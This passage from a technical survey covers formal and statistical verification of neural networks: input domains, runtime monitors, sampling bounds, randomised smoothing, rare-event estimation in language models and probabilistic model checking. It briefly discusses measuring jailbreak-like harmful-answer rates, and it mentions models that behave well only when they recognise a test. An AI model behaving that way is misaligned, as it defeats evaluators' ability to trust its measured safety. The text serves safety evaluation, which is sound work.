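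Researchers choose ε themselves, often to match earlier papers. The main evidence for their choice is that people barely notice changes this small. Khlaaf and Ryan call the resulting neighbourhoods arbitrary and conservative in *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems.

The ball also has the wrong shape for many everyday changes. If a photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes some values by the full 255 steps. A ball large enough to include the shifted picture would include almost every possible image. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that a large enough ball may contain the images produced by camera movement, but it contains so much else that the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

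### What a thousand proofs cover

Suppose a verifier proves local robustness around 1,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, and the ball around it spans at most 16/255 of each value's range. One ball therefore fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the space of possible images, and all 1,000 together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹¹.

Measuring coverage by volume makes it look worse than it is, because nearly all of that space consists of images of static. A fairer test is whether the next photograph the system receives will lie in one of the balls. It will only if all 3,072 of its values are within 8 steps of the corresponding values in a single test photograph. Even two pictures of the same parked car, taken a minute apart, would usually differ by more than that. The 1,000 proofs therefore cover only 1,000 small regions, and practically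 every future input will lie outside them. ISO/IEC acknowledges in its 2023 standard that the guarantees do not extend even to the other samples in the same dataset.

The proofs still have some use. If the 1,000 photographs are a random sample of what the system will receive, the share that the verifier certified estimates how often it would certify new ones. The system can also run the verifier on each new photograph as it arrives, which is computationally feasible if interval bounds suffice. But Khlaaf and Ryan object that nobody can list all the points near which a classifier should keep its label, so it is unclear what safety claim such proofs support. This objection is fair when the proofs cover a fixed list of test images, but it is weaker when the system computes a proof for each input it receives in service.

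### Safe regions built from clusters

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to decide where the regions should be and how large. It starts with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around shared centres, using as many clusters as there are labels. It then keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. Each finished cluster has a centre c, a label l and a radius r. The radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre, because the outer edge may contain few examples and belong partly to another label.

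For each wrong label l′, the verifier searches for an input x such that

‖x − c‖ ≤ r and score(x, l′) ≥ score(x, l).

If none exists, the network never gives the label l′ inside the region. Checking each label separately allows a partial guarantee. For example, a network that reads traffic lights might sometimes mistake green for yellow, but provably never mistake green for red.

Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, for which they had 2.66 million labelled inputs. These formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member. The researchers ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each and reported results for 36.

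| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| Proved safe against some wrong labels, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on every wrong label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These regions are better justified than balls of a fixed size, because each region includes the space between many examples that share a label, and its radius comes from the data. No verifier can check the underlying assumption that every input in a region should have that label. Aircraft experts confirmed this assumption for the 18 safe regions. Gopinath and colleagues warn that if the data is unrepresentative, the cluster and the network can give the same wrong label.

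The coverage is also modest. The 18 regions come from 7,100 clusters, and they lie well inside areas where one piece of advice is right, while the difficult decisions are near the borders. Reluplex could not handle the straight-line distance used to form the clusters, so the proofs use the sum of the absolute changes in all inputs instead. With five inputs, the resulting region has only about 5% of the intended region's volume. On handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs, Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the clusters it examined.

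### Rotations, camera movement and lighting

A physical change usually depends on a few numbers, such as an angle, even though it alters thousands of pixels. Let g(θ) be a photograph rotated by the angle θ. Software computes it by tracing each pixel back to its position in the original and blending the nearest pixel values there. The domain is the set of all g(θ) with θ between, say, −5 and 5 degrees.

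Each pixel's value follows an irregular curve as θ changes, so Cohen and colleagues enclose it between two straight lines:

Aθ + B ≤ g(θ) ≤ A′θ + B′.

They first fit the lower line to the pixel's values at a sample of angles. The value could dip below the line between those angles, so they compute a limit L on how fast the gap between value and line can change. If the gap is d in the middle of an interval of width w, it cannot fall below d − Lw/2 anywhere in that interval. With d = 0.02, L = 0.1 per degree and w = 1 degree, the lowest possible gap is −0.03, so lowering the line by 0.03 makes it a valid bound. They treat the upper line in the same way, and narrower intervals need smaller corrections. A verifier such as CROWN can then prove that the label stays the same at every angle in the range. Their program runs on graphics processors and is up to 526 times faster than the method it improves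 on.

Durand and colleagues extend the approach to a moving camera. When the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel whose line of sight makes an angle α with the camera's axis shows what was previously at the horizontal position

u₀ = c + f tan(α + ψ),

where c is the centre of the picture and f the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, a turn of one degree moves the centre of the picture by about 9 pixels. For changes of position as well as direction, they assume that the scene is flat, like a road sign or a runway, that the lens distortion is known, and that no object comes in between as the viewpoint changes. With this method they found systematic weaknesses to camera movement in some networks from the verifier competition, and further ones in a classifier for runways.

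Lighting can be simpler to specify, because multiplying every pixel value by a and adding b gives a crude model of contrast and brightness, and a range for a and a range for b define the domain exactly. For a network that reads distances and speeds, sensor error is a box around the reading, as wide as the instrument's error. Snow and lens flare have no such simple formula. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* presents a 2025 method that lets several objects in one picture change in different ways.

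Engineers still choose these ranges, but in degrees or metres, so they can compare them with measurements of how far a camera mount moves. These measurements are much better evidence than whether a pixel change is visible. However, the formula only rearranges one photograph. A camera that turns also captures scenery outside the original frame, which the software has to fill in, for instance with black. The domain therefore contains these artificial pictures instead of the ones a camera would take. Each proof also still starts from a single photograph, so inputs that fall between photographs remain uncovered.

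### Written operating conditions

An operational design domain is the written list of conditions under which a system is meant to operate, such as daylight, dry roads and a maximum speed. ISO/IEC defines a domain similarly, as a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. In its face capture example, the minimum face size is 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible.

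If the network's inputs are themselves physical quantities, engineers can translate such conditions directly into a box, which gives each input its own range. They may need extra constraints to exclude combinations that do not occur. Suppose a car may drive at up to 60 km/h on dry roads and 40 km/h in rain. Separate ranges for speed and weather would allow 60 km/h in rain. If v is the speed in km/h and w is 0 for dry roads and 1 for rain, the inequality v ≤ 60 − 20w removes that case. A proof over the resulting set covers every permitted combination, including those that never appeared in a test.

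The manufacturer normally chooses the limits on inputs based on physical laws, operating rules or records of past use. Some of these support a limit better than others. A speed limiter in the car enforces its limit, but a car could still exceed 60 km/h even if no recorded car has done so.

A condition such as "dry road" cannot be translated into a practical inequality on a camera's pixel values. ISO/IEC acknowledges that meaningful input values are harder to define when individual inputs have no meaning by themselves. Khlaaf and Ryan argue that the perception systems of autonomous vehicles have no bounded specification that could be formalised and proved. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables of rush-hour traffic. Conditions on weather and scenery are therefore stated only in words, and the proof covers at most the geometric part of the operational design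 domain.

### Images from a generative model

A generative model can supply the missing formula. It is a network G that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Some of the numbers describe the situation, such as an aircraft's position s, and the others, called latent inputs z, control the remaining variation in appearance. The domain is

C = {G(s, z) : s in S, every entry of z between −r and r}.

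Engineers join G to the network f that they want to verify and treat f(G(s, z)) as one larger network, whose only inputs are s and z. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting positions and gets close to the centre within a finite time, provided that G can produce the camera's images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) replaces the box of latent inputs with regions bounded by linear inequalities. The approach is popular for lack of an alternative. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real-world images mathematically.

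Here the training photographs mostly determine which inputs count as reasonable, along with the engineer's choice of r. A small r excludes unusual scenes, and a large one may admit unrecognizable images. The 2021 work evaluates the generator G by recall, which is meant to measure how well the generated images cover the real ones. But if all the available photographs show dry runways, G may never generate a wet one, and a recall score computed from the same photographs would not reveal the omission.

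A real photograph almost never matches a generated one in every pixel, so the proof may strictly cover no real photographs. Engineers can add a ball of radius ε around each generated image, but ε must be at least as large as G's worst error on any pixel. That error can be large near sharp edges, and a large ε again admits many meaningless images to the set.

### Sets that are too small or too large

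A set of reasonable inputs can omit inputs that occur in real use and include others that never occur. The example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows both errors. Suppose that in real use x₁ never exceeds 0.7 and |x₁| + |x₂| never exceeds 1. The output then never exceeds 1.4, so y ≤ 1.5 holds for every input that occurs.

An engineer who sets R to x₁ ≤ 0.5 gets a valid proof, but it does not cover real inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.7. One who only limits x₁ to 0.7 gets a counterexample at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 1, where y is 1.7. That point breaks the second condition, |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, and never occurs. The verifier's answer is correct for the set it received, and adding the missing condition to R makes the claim true.

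Similarly, for the aircraft clusters, the networks' developers told Gopinath and colleagues that a counterexample was more likely to be a genuine error if its heading and speeds matched those of nearby, correctly classified inputs. When Reluplex searched again with these three values fixed, it found no counterexample in two of the six clusters. It found counterexamples in the other four, but the experts considered them borderline cases of little importance.

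An input set that is too large is easier to notice than one that is too small. If the set is too large, the engineer gets a counterexample or a timeout and has to deal with it. Seshia and colleagues expect broad models of traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. But the verifier returns "proved" when the set is too small, and nobody has a reason to look further. A developer under pressure to deliver a proof will therefore tend to choose a set that is too small, and a reviewer should spend more time on what the set leaves out than on the proof.

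### Monitoring the boundary

The usual remedy is a monitor M that checks each input while the system runs. If M accepts the input, the network handles it. Otherwise a fallback takes over, for example by slowing the car or alerting a pilot. This works like the output checkers described earlier, except that M checks the input and doesn't need a way to judge the answer. The combined system satisfies the property for every input if the network satisfies it throughout R, the fallback always satisfies it, and M never accepts an input outside R.

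The condition on M is itself a claim about every input the system can receive. For a box, M only has to compare each input with two limits, and engineers can verify such a program completely. For clusters, M computes the distance to each centre, which is nearly as easy to verify. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, another part of the York guidance, suggest using verified regions as run-time guards in this way. With the 1,000 balls around photographs, however, the guard would reject almost every new picture, so the car would almost always run on its fallback.

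For rotations and generated images, the monitor M can search for an angle or a latent input that reproduces the picture. If it finds one, the picture is certainly in the set. If the search fails, M has to reject the picture, even though it may be in the set. A condition such as "no fog" can't be checked this way, so the monitor would probably be another trained classifier, which would make errors of its own.

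Suppose that 1% of inputs lie outside R, and that such a classifier misses 5% of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the inputs inside R. Of 100,000 inputs, 1,000 lie outside, and 50 of these reach the network with no proof covering them. The monitor also triggers 2,930 handovers, of which 1,980 are false alarms. The 5% estimate comes from kinds of departure that somebody thought to test. The monitor matters most for kinds that nobody anticipated, and its miss rate on those may be much higher.

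Detection also takes time. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its monitor needs half a second to recognise fog, the car drives 15 metres outside the proved conditions before the monitor reacts. If conditions worsen gradually, engineers can set a stricter limit that triggers the handover before the car leaves R. The fallback must also work in fog, which the proof about the main network does not cover.

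### What standards and guidance require

The 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, requires a domain to be determined by a set of clearly defined attributes. It recommends that the domain be sufficient for the intended task, that training data be representative of the data expected in use, and that the attributes have bounds in the robustness specification. These rules make developers write the boundary down, but they set no minimum for how much of the real environment the proofs must cover. A companion part on statistical methods was still a draft when BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) appeared in February.

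A broader technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, is also unfinished. ISO/IEC put a final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) to a vote between July and September 2025, referred it back to the committee in October, and has since produced a second final draft (ISO/IEC, 2026). The 2025 draft calls for continuous monitoring in real-world conditions after the proof. It warns that the environment can change. For example, engineers have tested autonomous cars mostly among human drivers, but the cars will increasingly meet each other.

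If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a claim, the 2025 draft recommends strengthening the precondition on the inputs, the postcondition on the outputs or both until it can. Strengthening the precondition shrinks R. This is harmless if the inputs removed cannot occur, but risky otherwise, because they are then ruled out due to the solver's limits rather than the conditions of use. A developer who follows this advice should record each reduction and explain why the excluded inputs will not arise or what will handle them.

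In the York guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask for roughly this kind of justification. They want the evidence to cover all the requirements and operating conditions of the intended use, and to concern changes that matter in context. For a car, robustness to weather matters more than robustness to image contrast. They also want developers to state the assumptions and limitations clearly enough for regulators and other users to understand them.

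## Guarantees obtained by sampling

An engineer who cannot prove that a property holds for every input in a set can still test a random sample. If each input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the results support a specified-strategy claim for the simplest kind of strategy, one that ignores the system's earlier outputs. The claim bounds how often the property fails under that distribution but does not rule out failures on individual inputs.

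In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that safety-critical systems with trained components should aim for statistical guarantees. In their view, formal verifiers cannot handle modern networks, and failures of such networks are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. They define the failure rate as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. The probability of each input comes from the operational profile, a distribution describing how people will use the system.

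### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose the true failure rate is p. Then n independent draws all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean sample is unlikely, so testers report the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

After 300 samples with no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million samples with no failures, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the one-in-a-million bound only increases the number of samples to 6.9 million. If one of n samples fails, the 95% bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

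The main advantage of sampling over the methods described so far is that the formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of its inputs, and the tester only needs to see outputs. However, the tester has to fix n in advance and report every test. The bound is not valid if the tester repeats a failed test until one passes, or repairs the system and reruns the same inputs.

A confidence level of 95% means that the procedure produces a false bound in at most 5% of tests, whatever the true failure rate. For the example network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a uniform draw from the full square violates the limit y ≤ 1.5 with probability 9/64, or 14.1%, so twenty draws contain no violation about 5% of the time. The tester would then report an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate, which is slightly too low.

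The probability that a reported bound is true depends on how common bad systems were before the test, and it can be far below the 95% confidence level. Suppose a supplier submits 1,000 networks, of which 990 fail on 14.1% of inputs and ten never fail. If a tester draws 20 inputs for each network, about 48 of the bad networks show no failures and pass, along with all ten good ones. The bound of 13.9% is then false for about 48 of the 58 networks that passed.

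Even a true bound on the failure rate may allow many failures. A language model that answers a billion queries a day and fails on one in a million fails a thousand times a day.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about the worst input within a certain distance of a given input. The technique is called randomised smoothing, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its standard form in 2019. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

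Suppose f gives the label A to a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns A for every image whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise of σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16.

The proof uses the cloud of noisy copies around x. Moving the image by a distance d moves the centre of the cloud by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. The classifier f may label the points in any way, as long as 99% of the original cloud gets the label A. In the worst case, all the points with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary, 2.33 standard deviations from x in the direction of the move. Even then, more than half of the cloud gets the label A until the centre reaches this boundary, at d = 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. The proof makes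 no assumptions about f, which can be a network of any size.

The program estimates p by sampling. It picks a candidate label from a small first sample, then draws fresh noisy copies. If it draws 299 and all get that label, the zero-failure bound gives p ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. The radius grows slowly with the number of copies. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, 100,000 unanimous copies give a radius of 1.9, and a million give about 2.2.

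If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 is enough to turn one value from black to white. The same distance spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes each value by about 5 of its 255 steps.

The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, but f may still change its label after a tiny change to x. The guarantee therefore requires running g, which means classifying many noisy copies of each photograph. Since a finite sample only estimates the most common label, the system has a small chance of error and may have to abstain.

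Noise also reduces accuracy, because f has to recognise pictures covered in static. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by removing the noise with an image-generating model before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. These figures are high for such large images, but the distance is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by about a third of one brightness step.

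### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a sample to predict a range for the next output. The program draws n inputs, runs the network on each and scores every output. In the example, the score could be y itself. If the next input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores. It is therefore at or below the k-th smallest of the first n scores with probability at least k/(n + 1). After 99 uniform draws from the square, the next y exceeds the largest so far with probability at most 1%.

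This argument requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but ninety-nine camera frames from dry roads followed by one in fog are not, because the last frame differs systematically from the others.

The 1% figure is an average over all the samples of 99 that the tester might have drawn. If a sample happens to contain no high values, later outputs will fall outside its range more often. For any one sample, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate, with 95% confidence. Someone who computes a range once and relies on it for a million inputs should use the 3% figure.

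According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verification tool NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction. This mode scales better to large networks and inputs than the tool's star sets but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Failures too rare to sample

If failures are much rarer than one in n, a sample of n inputs will usually contain none, so the tester cannot tell a rate of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻¹². Importance sampling addresses this by drawing inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common. To correct for the change, it weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one.

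In the example network, the claim that y is at most 1.999998 fails for about one uniform draw in two million. All the violations have x₁ above 0.999998. A tester can instead draw x₁ only from the strip between that value and 1, and x₂ from its whole range. This makes every point in the strip a million times as likely to be drawn, so each violation is counted as one millionth. Half of the draws violate the claim, which gives the correct failure rate of 0.5 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand draws are enough to estimate this rate within a few per cent.

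The method works only if the sampling covers every kind of failure. If the tester drew only positive values of x₂, half of the draws would still be violations, but the estimate would be half the true rate, and the tester could not detect the error from the sample.

In a real network nobody knows where the failures are, so a program has to search for them. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two importance-sampling methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The methods estimate how often random text of a given kind, such as hexadecimal digits or Spanish words, makes the model choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs for each combination of model and kind of text, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was then allowed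 65,536 runs.

Both methods use gradients to find input tokens that make the target more likely. One treats each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which can work without finding a failing input. Their main version records the internal values just before the output for each sampled text and splits these values into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines each first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate.

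Extrapolation would do better in some other cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. No feasible search finds an input with a given hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise this comparison because Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' outputs before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine steps with a probability of one tenth each make an event of probability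 10⁻⁹. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. They conclude that the best method depends on whether underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain, because they were estimated from 4.3 billion runs, in which an event of probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can occasionally produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, according to an automated judge. When it chose its words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to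 74% of them.

To estimate such probabilities, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then apply the usual correction for the alteration. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by training the altered model to produce the event more often while keeping it close to the original. They tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the observed correction factors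 to certify that the altered model covers routes to failure they have not seen, which is the same problem as drawing only positive values of x₂.

Importance sampling guarantees a lower bound on the failure rate at a chosen confidence level. Its estimates are never negative and on average do not exceed the true rate, so by Markov's inequality the probability that an estimate is more than 20 times the true rate is at most 5%. If the estimate is 10⁻⁶, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. But a safety claim needs an upper bound, which requires knowing how large the correction factors can be for failures the sample missed.

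### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer may also want to predict the worst of 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first measure how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n,

−log Q(n) = Cn⁻ᵏ,

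and estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose one query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with probability at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the formula predicts that it will shrink by the same factor for every further tenfold increase. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 1 in 500, and one in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

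Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been much further off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

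A failure rate can also be estimated without drawing samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass an approximate description of the input distribution through the network layer by layer, much as bound propagation does with a set. Using about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary samples, they estimated probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a typical error below 30%. But their networks had random weights, and the method has no good guarantees for trained ones.

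The table shows which results are bounds and what each method assumes.

| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random sample | Upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated confidence | Later inputs follow the sampled distribution |
| Randomised smoothing | Radius within which the label stays the same, at a stated confidence | The system runs the smoothed classifier |
| Conformal prediction | Upper bound on the probability that the next output leaves the range | The inputs are exchangeable |
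| Importance sampling | Estimate, with a lower bound on the failure rate | The new distribution covers every kind of failure |
| Activation extrapolation | Estimate | The internal values follow an assumed pattern |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest queries | Estimate | The trend continues beyond the test |

### When the inputs change or an adversary chooses them

The main objection to sampling is that inputs in deployment will not follow the distribution that the tester sampled from. How much this matters depends on how far the two distributions differ. If the failure rate in the test is p and no input is more than K times as likely in deployment, the failure rate in deployment is at most Kp. With K at 1,000, a rate of one in a million could rise to one in a thousand. If 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that the test distribution never produces, the test gives no information about them,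 and the overall failure rate could be 1% or more.

Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without intending to attack the model could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A rate measured on one set of wordings may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and suggest using past queries or a small public trial to meet this assumption. Such data helps with ordinary use, but users change their habits, and attackers adjust their queries to the model.

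No value of K is useful against an adversary, because an attacker can submit the same failing input every time. For text, even a tiny failure rate can leave an enormous number of failing inputs. There are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean that roughly 10⁴⁶⁴ of them fail.

A tester can include attackers in the distribution. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often users get a language model to break its safety rules if a stated fraction of them are hostile. This is more realistic than ignoring attackers, but the estimate depends on that fraction and on how the simulated attackers behave. Real attackers may know better methods or learn from the model's earlier answers.

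To address models that behave well only when they recognise a test, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. If every input in a set R has probability at least ε, a total failure rate below ε would prove a reasonable-domain claim: no input in R can fail, because a single failure would contribute at least ε. But if R contains all texts of 100 tokens, ε can be at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The methods described above have been tested only down to 10⁻⁹ and do not give upper bounds there.

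The objection does not apply when the system itself draws the random numbers. In randomised smoothing, an attacker chooses the image but the system adds the noise afterwards, so the attacker cannot change the noise distribution and the certificate holds for every image within the radius. Estimates for a fixed prompt have a similar advantage because the randomness comes from the model's sampling of words, but a user who changes the prompt also changes the probability being estimated.

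## Guarantees under a specified strategy

Many systems receive inputs that depend on their own earlier behaviour, which independent sampling does not account for. A car's steering affects what its camera records next, and a chatbot's users respond to its answers. In a closed loop like this, one bad output can lead to an input that the system would otherwise never have received. A guarantee therefore has to cover whole sequences of inputs produced by a specified set of strategies.

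### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such sequences is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a model of an AI system and its surroundings, each state includes the current situation and the contents of the system's memory. The actions are the environment's choices, such as what another driver does, and the transition probabilities include the system's response.

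A strategy here chooses an action at every step, and papers also call it a policy, a scheduler or an adversary. Fixing the strategy leaves only chance and turns the process into a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability. If Prσ(fail) is the probability of failure under the strategy σ, the three claims differ only in their quantifier:

- Exhaustive claim: for every strategy σ, Prσ(fail) ≤ δ.
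- Reasonable-domain claim: for every strategy σ in a stated class, Prσ(fail) ≤ δ.
- Specified-strategy claim: for one stated strategy σ, Prσ(fail) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0, a guarantee under every strategy is the exhaustive claim of the earlier sections. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines verification this way, so a requirement counts as satisfied only if it holds under every strategy. Model checking software can also search for a single strategy that meets the requirement, which is useful when the controller, not the environment, makes the choices.

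### Two steps with two choices

Suppose a system runs for two steps, and the environment chooses A or B at each step. The system fails with probability 0.01 after A and 0.2 after B. We can find the worst strategy by working backwards from the last step, where B is worse and gives a failure probability of 0.2. In the first step, choosing A leads to a total failure probability of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, and choosing B leads to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The maximum failure probability over all strategies is therefore 0.36.

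If the environment may use B only once, the state must also record whether it has used B. Using B first leaves only A for the last step, and the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. Saving B for the last step gives the same total. If the environment always chooses A, the total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

| Strategies covered | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| All | 0.36 |
| Those that use B at most once | 0.208 |
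| Always A | 0.0199 |

An environment that chooses at random cannot exceed these limits, because its failure probability is an average over strategies that make no random choices. An environment that picks B with probability 0.1 at each step causes failure with probability 0.057. The number of steps matters much more. Under the strategy "always A", the system fails within 100 steps with probability 0.63.

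### How model checkers find the worst strategy

A probabilistic model checker applies the same backward reasoning to processes with many states and no fixed end. Let v(s) be the highest probability of eventual failure from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure and 0 if failure is impossible from s. In every other state,

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The equation needs no record of the history, because for eventual failure some worst strategy always looks only at the current state and makes no random choices. A claim about infinitely many strategies, including ones with unlimited memory, thus reduces to one number per state. For a restricted class with a budget, such as "B at most once", the program adds the remaining budget to the state. For a single fixed strategy the maximum disappears, which leaves an ordinary system of linear equations.

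Linear programming solves the general problem exactly, but *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. Most tools use value iteration, which starts with v at 0 everywhere except at the failures, then applies the equation repeatedly. The values rise towards the true ones, but until about a decade ago the popular tools had no sound rule for when to stop.

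For example, a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step and otherwise stays as it is will certainly fail eventually. But the first round of value iteration raises v by only 10⁻⁷, so a program that stops once the changes fall below 10⁻⁶ would report that failure almost never happens. Newer methods also compute an upper bound. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) does this by tracking the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. In a Markov chain, the k-step result is too low by at most that probability.

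*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm, one of the main tools, on a children's board game. Players throw a die to collect fruit before a raven reaches the orchard, and one face lets them choose the fruit. The model has 22,469 states, and the best strategy wins with probability 0.631. With an allowed error of up to 0.1, Storm returned 0.58.

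Under the winning strategy, the probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.773, but a strategy aimed at picking cherries reaches 0.912. If picking all the cherries counted as failure, a certificate for the winning strategy would considerably understate the worst-case probability of failure.

The computation time grows polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Storm can often shrink a model by merging states that behave alike, which removed 95% of the states in the board game.

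A fixed strategy can make the model much smaller, because the program only needs the states that the strategy reaches. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC uses this for trained controllers. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the controller for an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats. Storm then analyses the resulting Markov chain, in which the controller's own strategy is fixed and everything else is random. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a learned policy for maintaining a network of bridges.

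The exact problem is harder when the environment's strategy can depend only on partial observations, because no algorithm can always decide whether some such strategy makes the failure probability exceed a given threshold. An upper bound over all strategies still holds for these restricted ones, though it may be higher than necessary. When Volk and colleagues let another player secretly remove fruit before the game, the best strategy won with probability 0.660, compared with 0.666 for one that could see the trees.

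### Fair strategies

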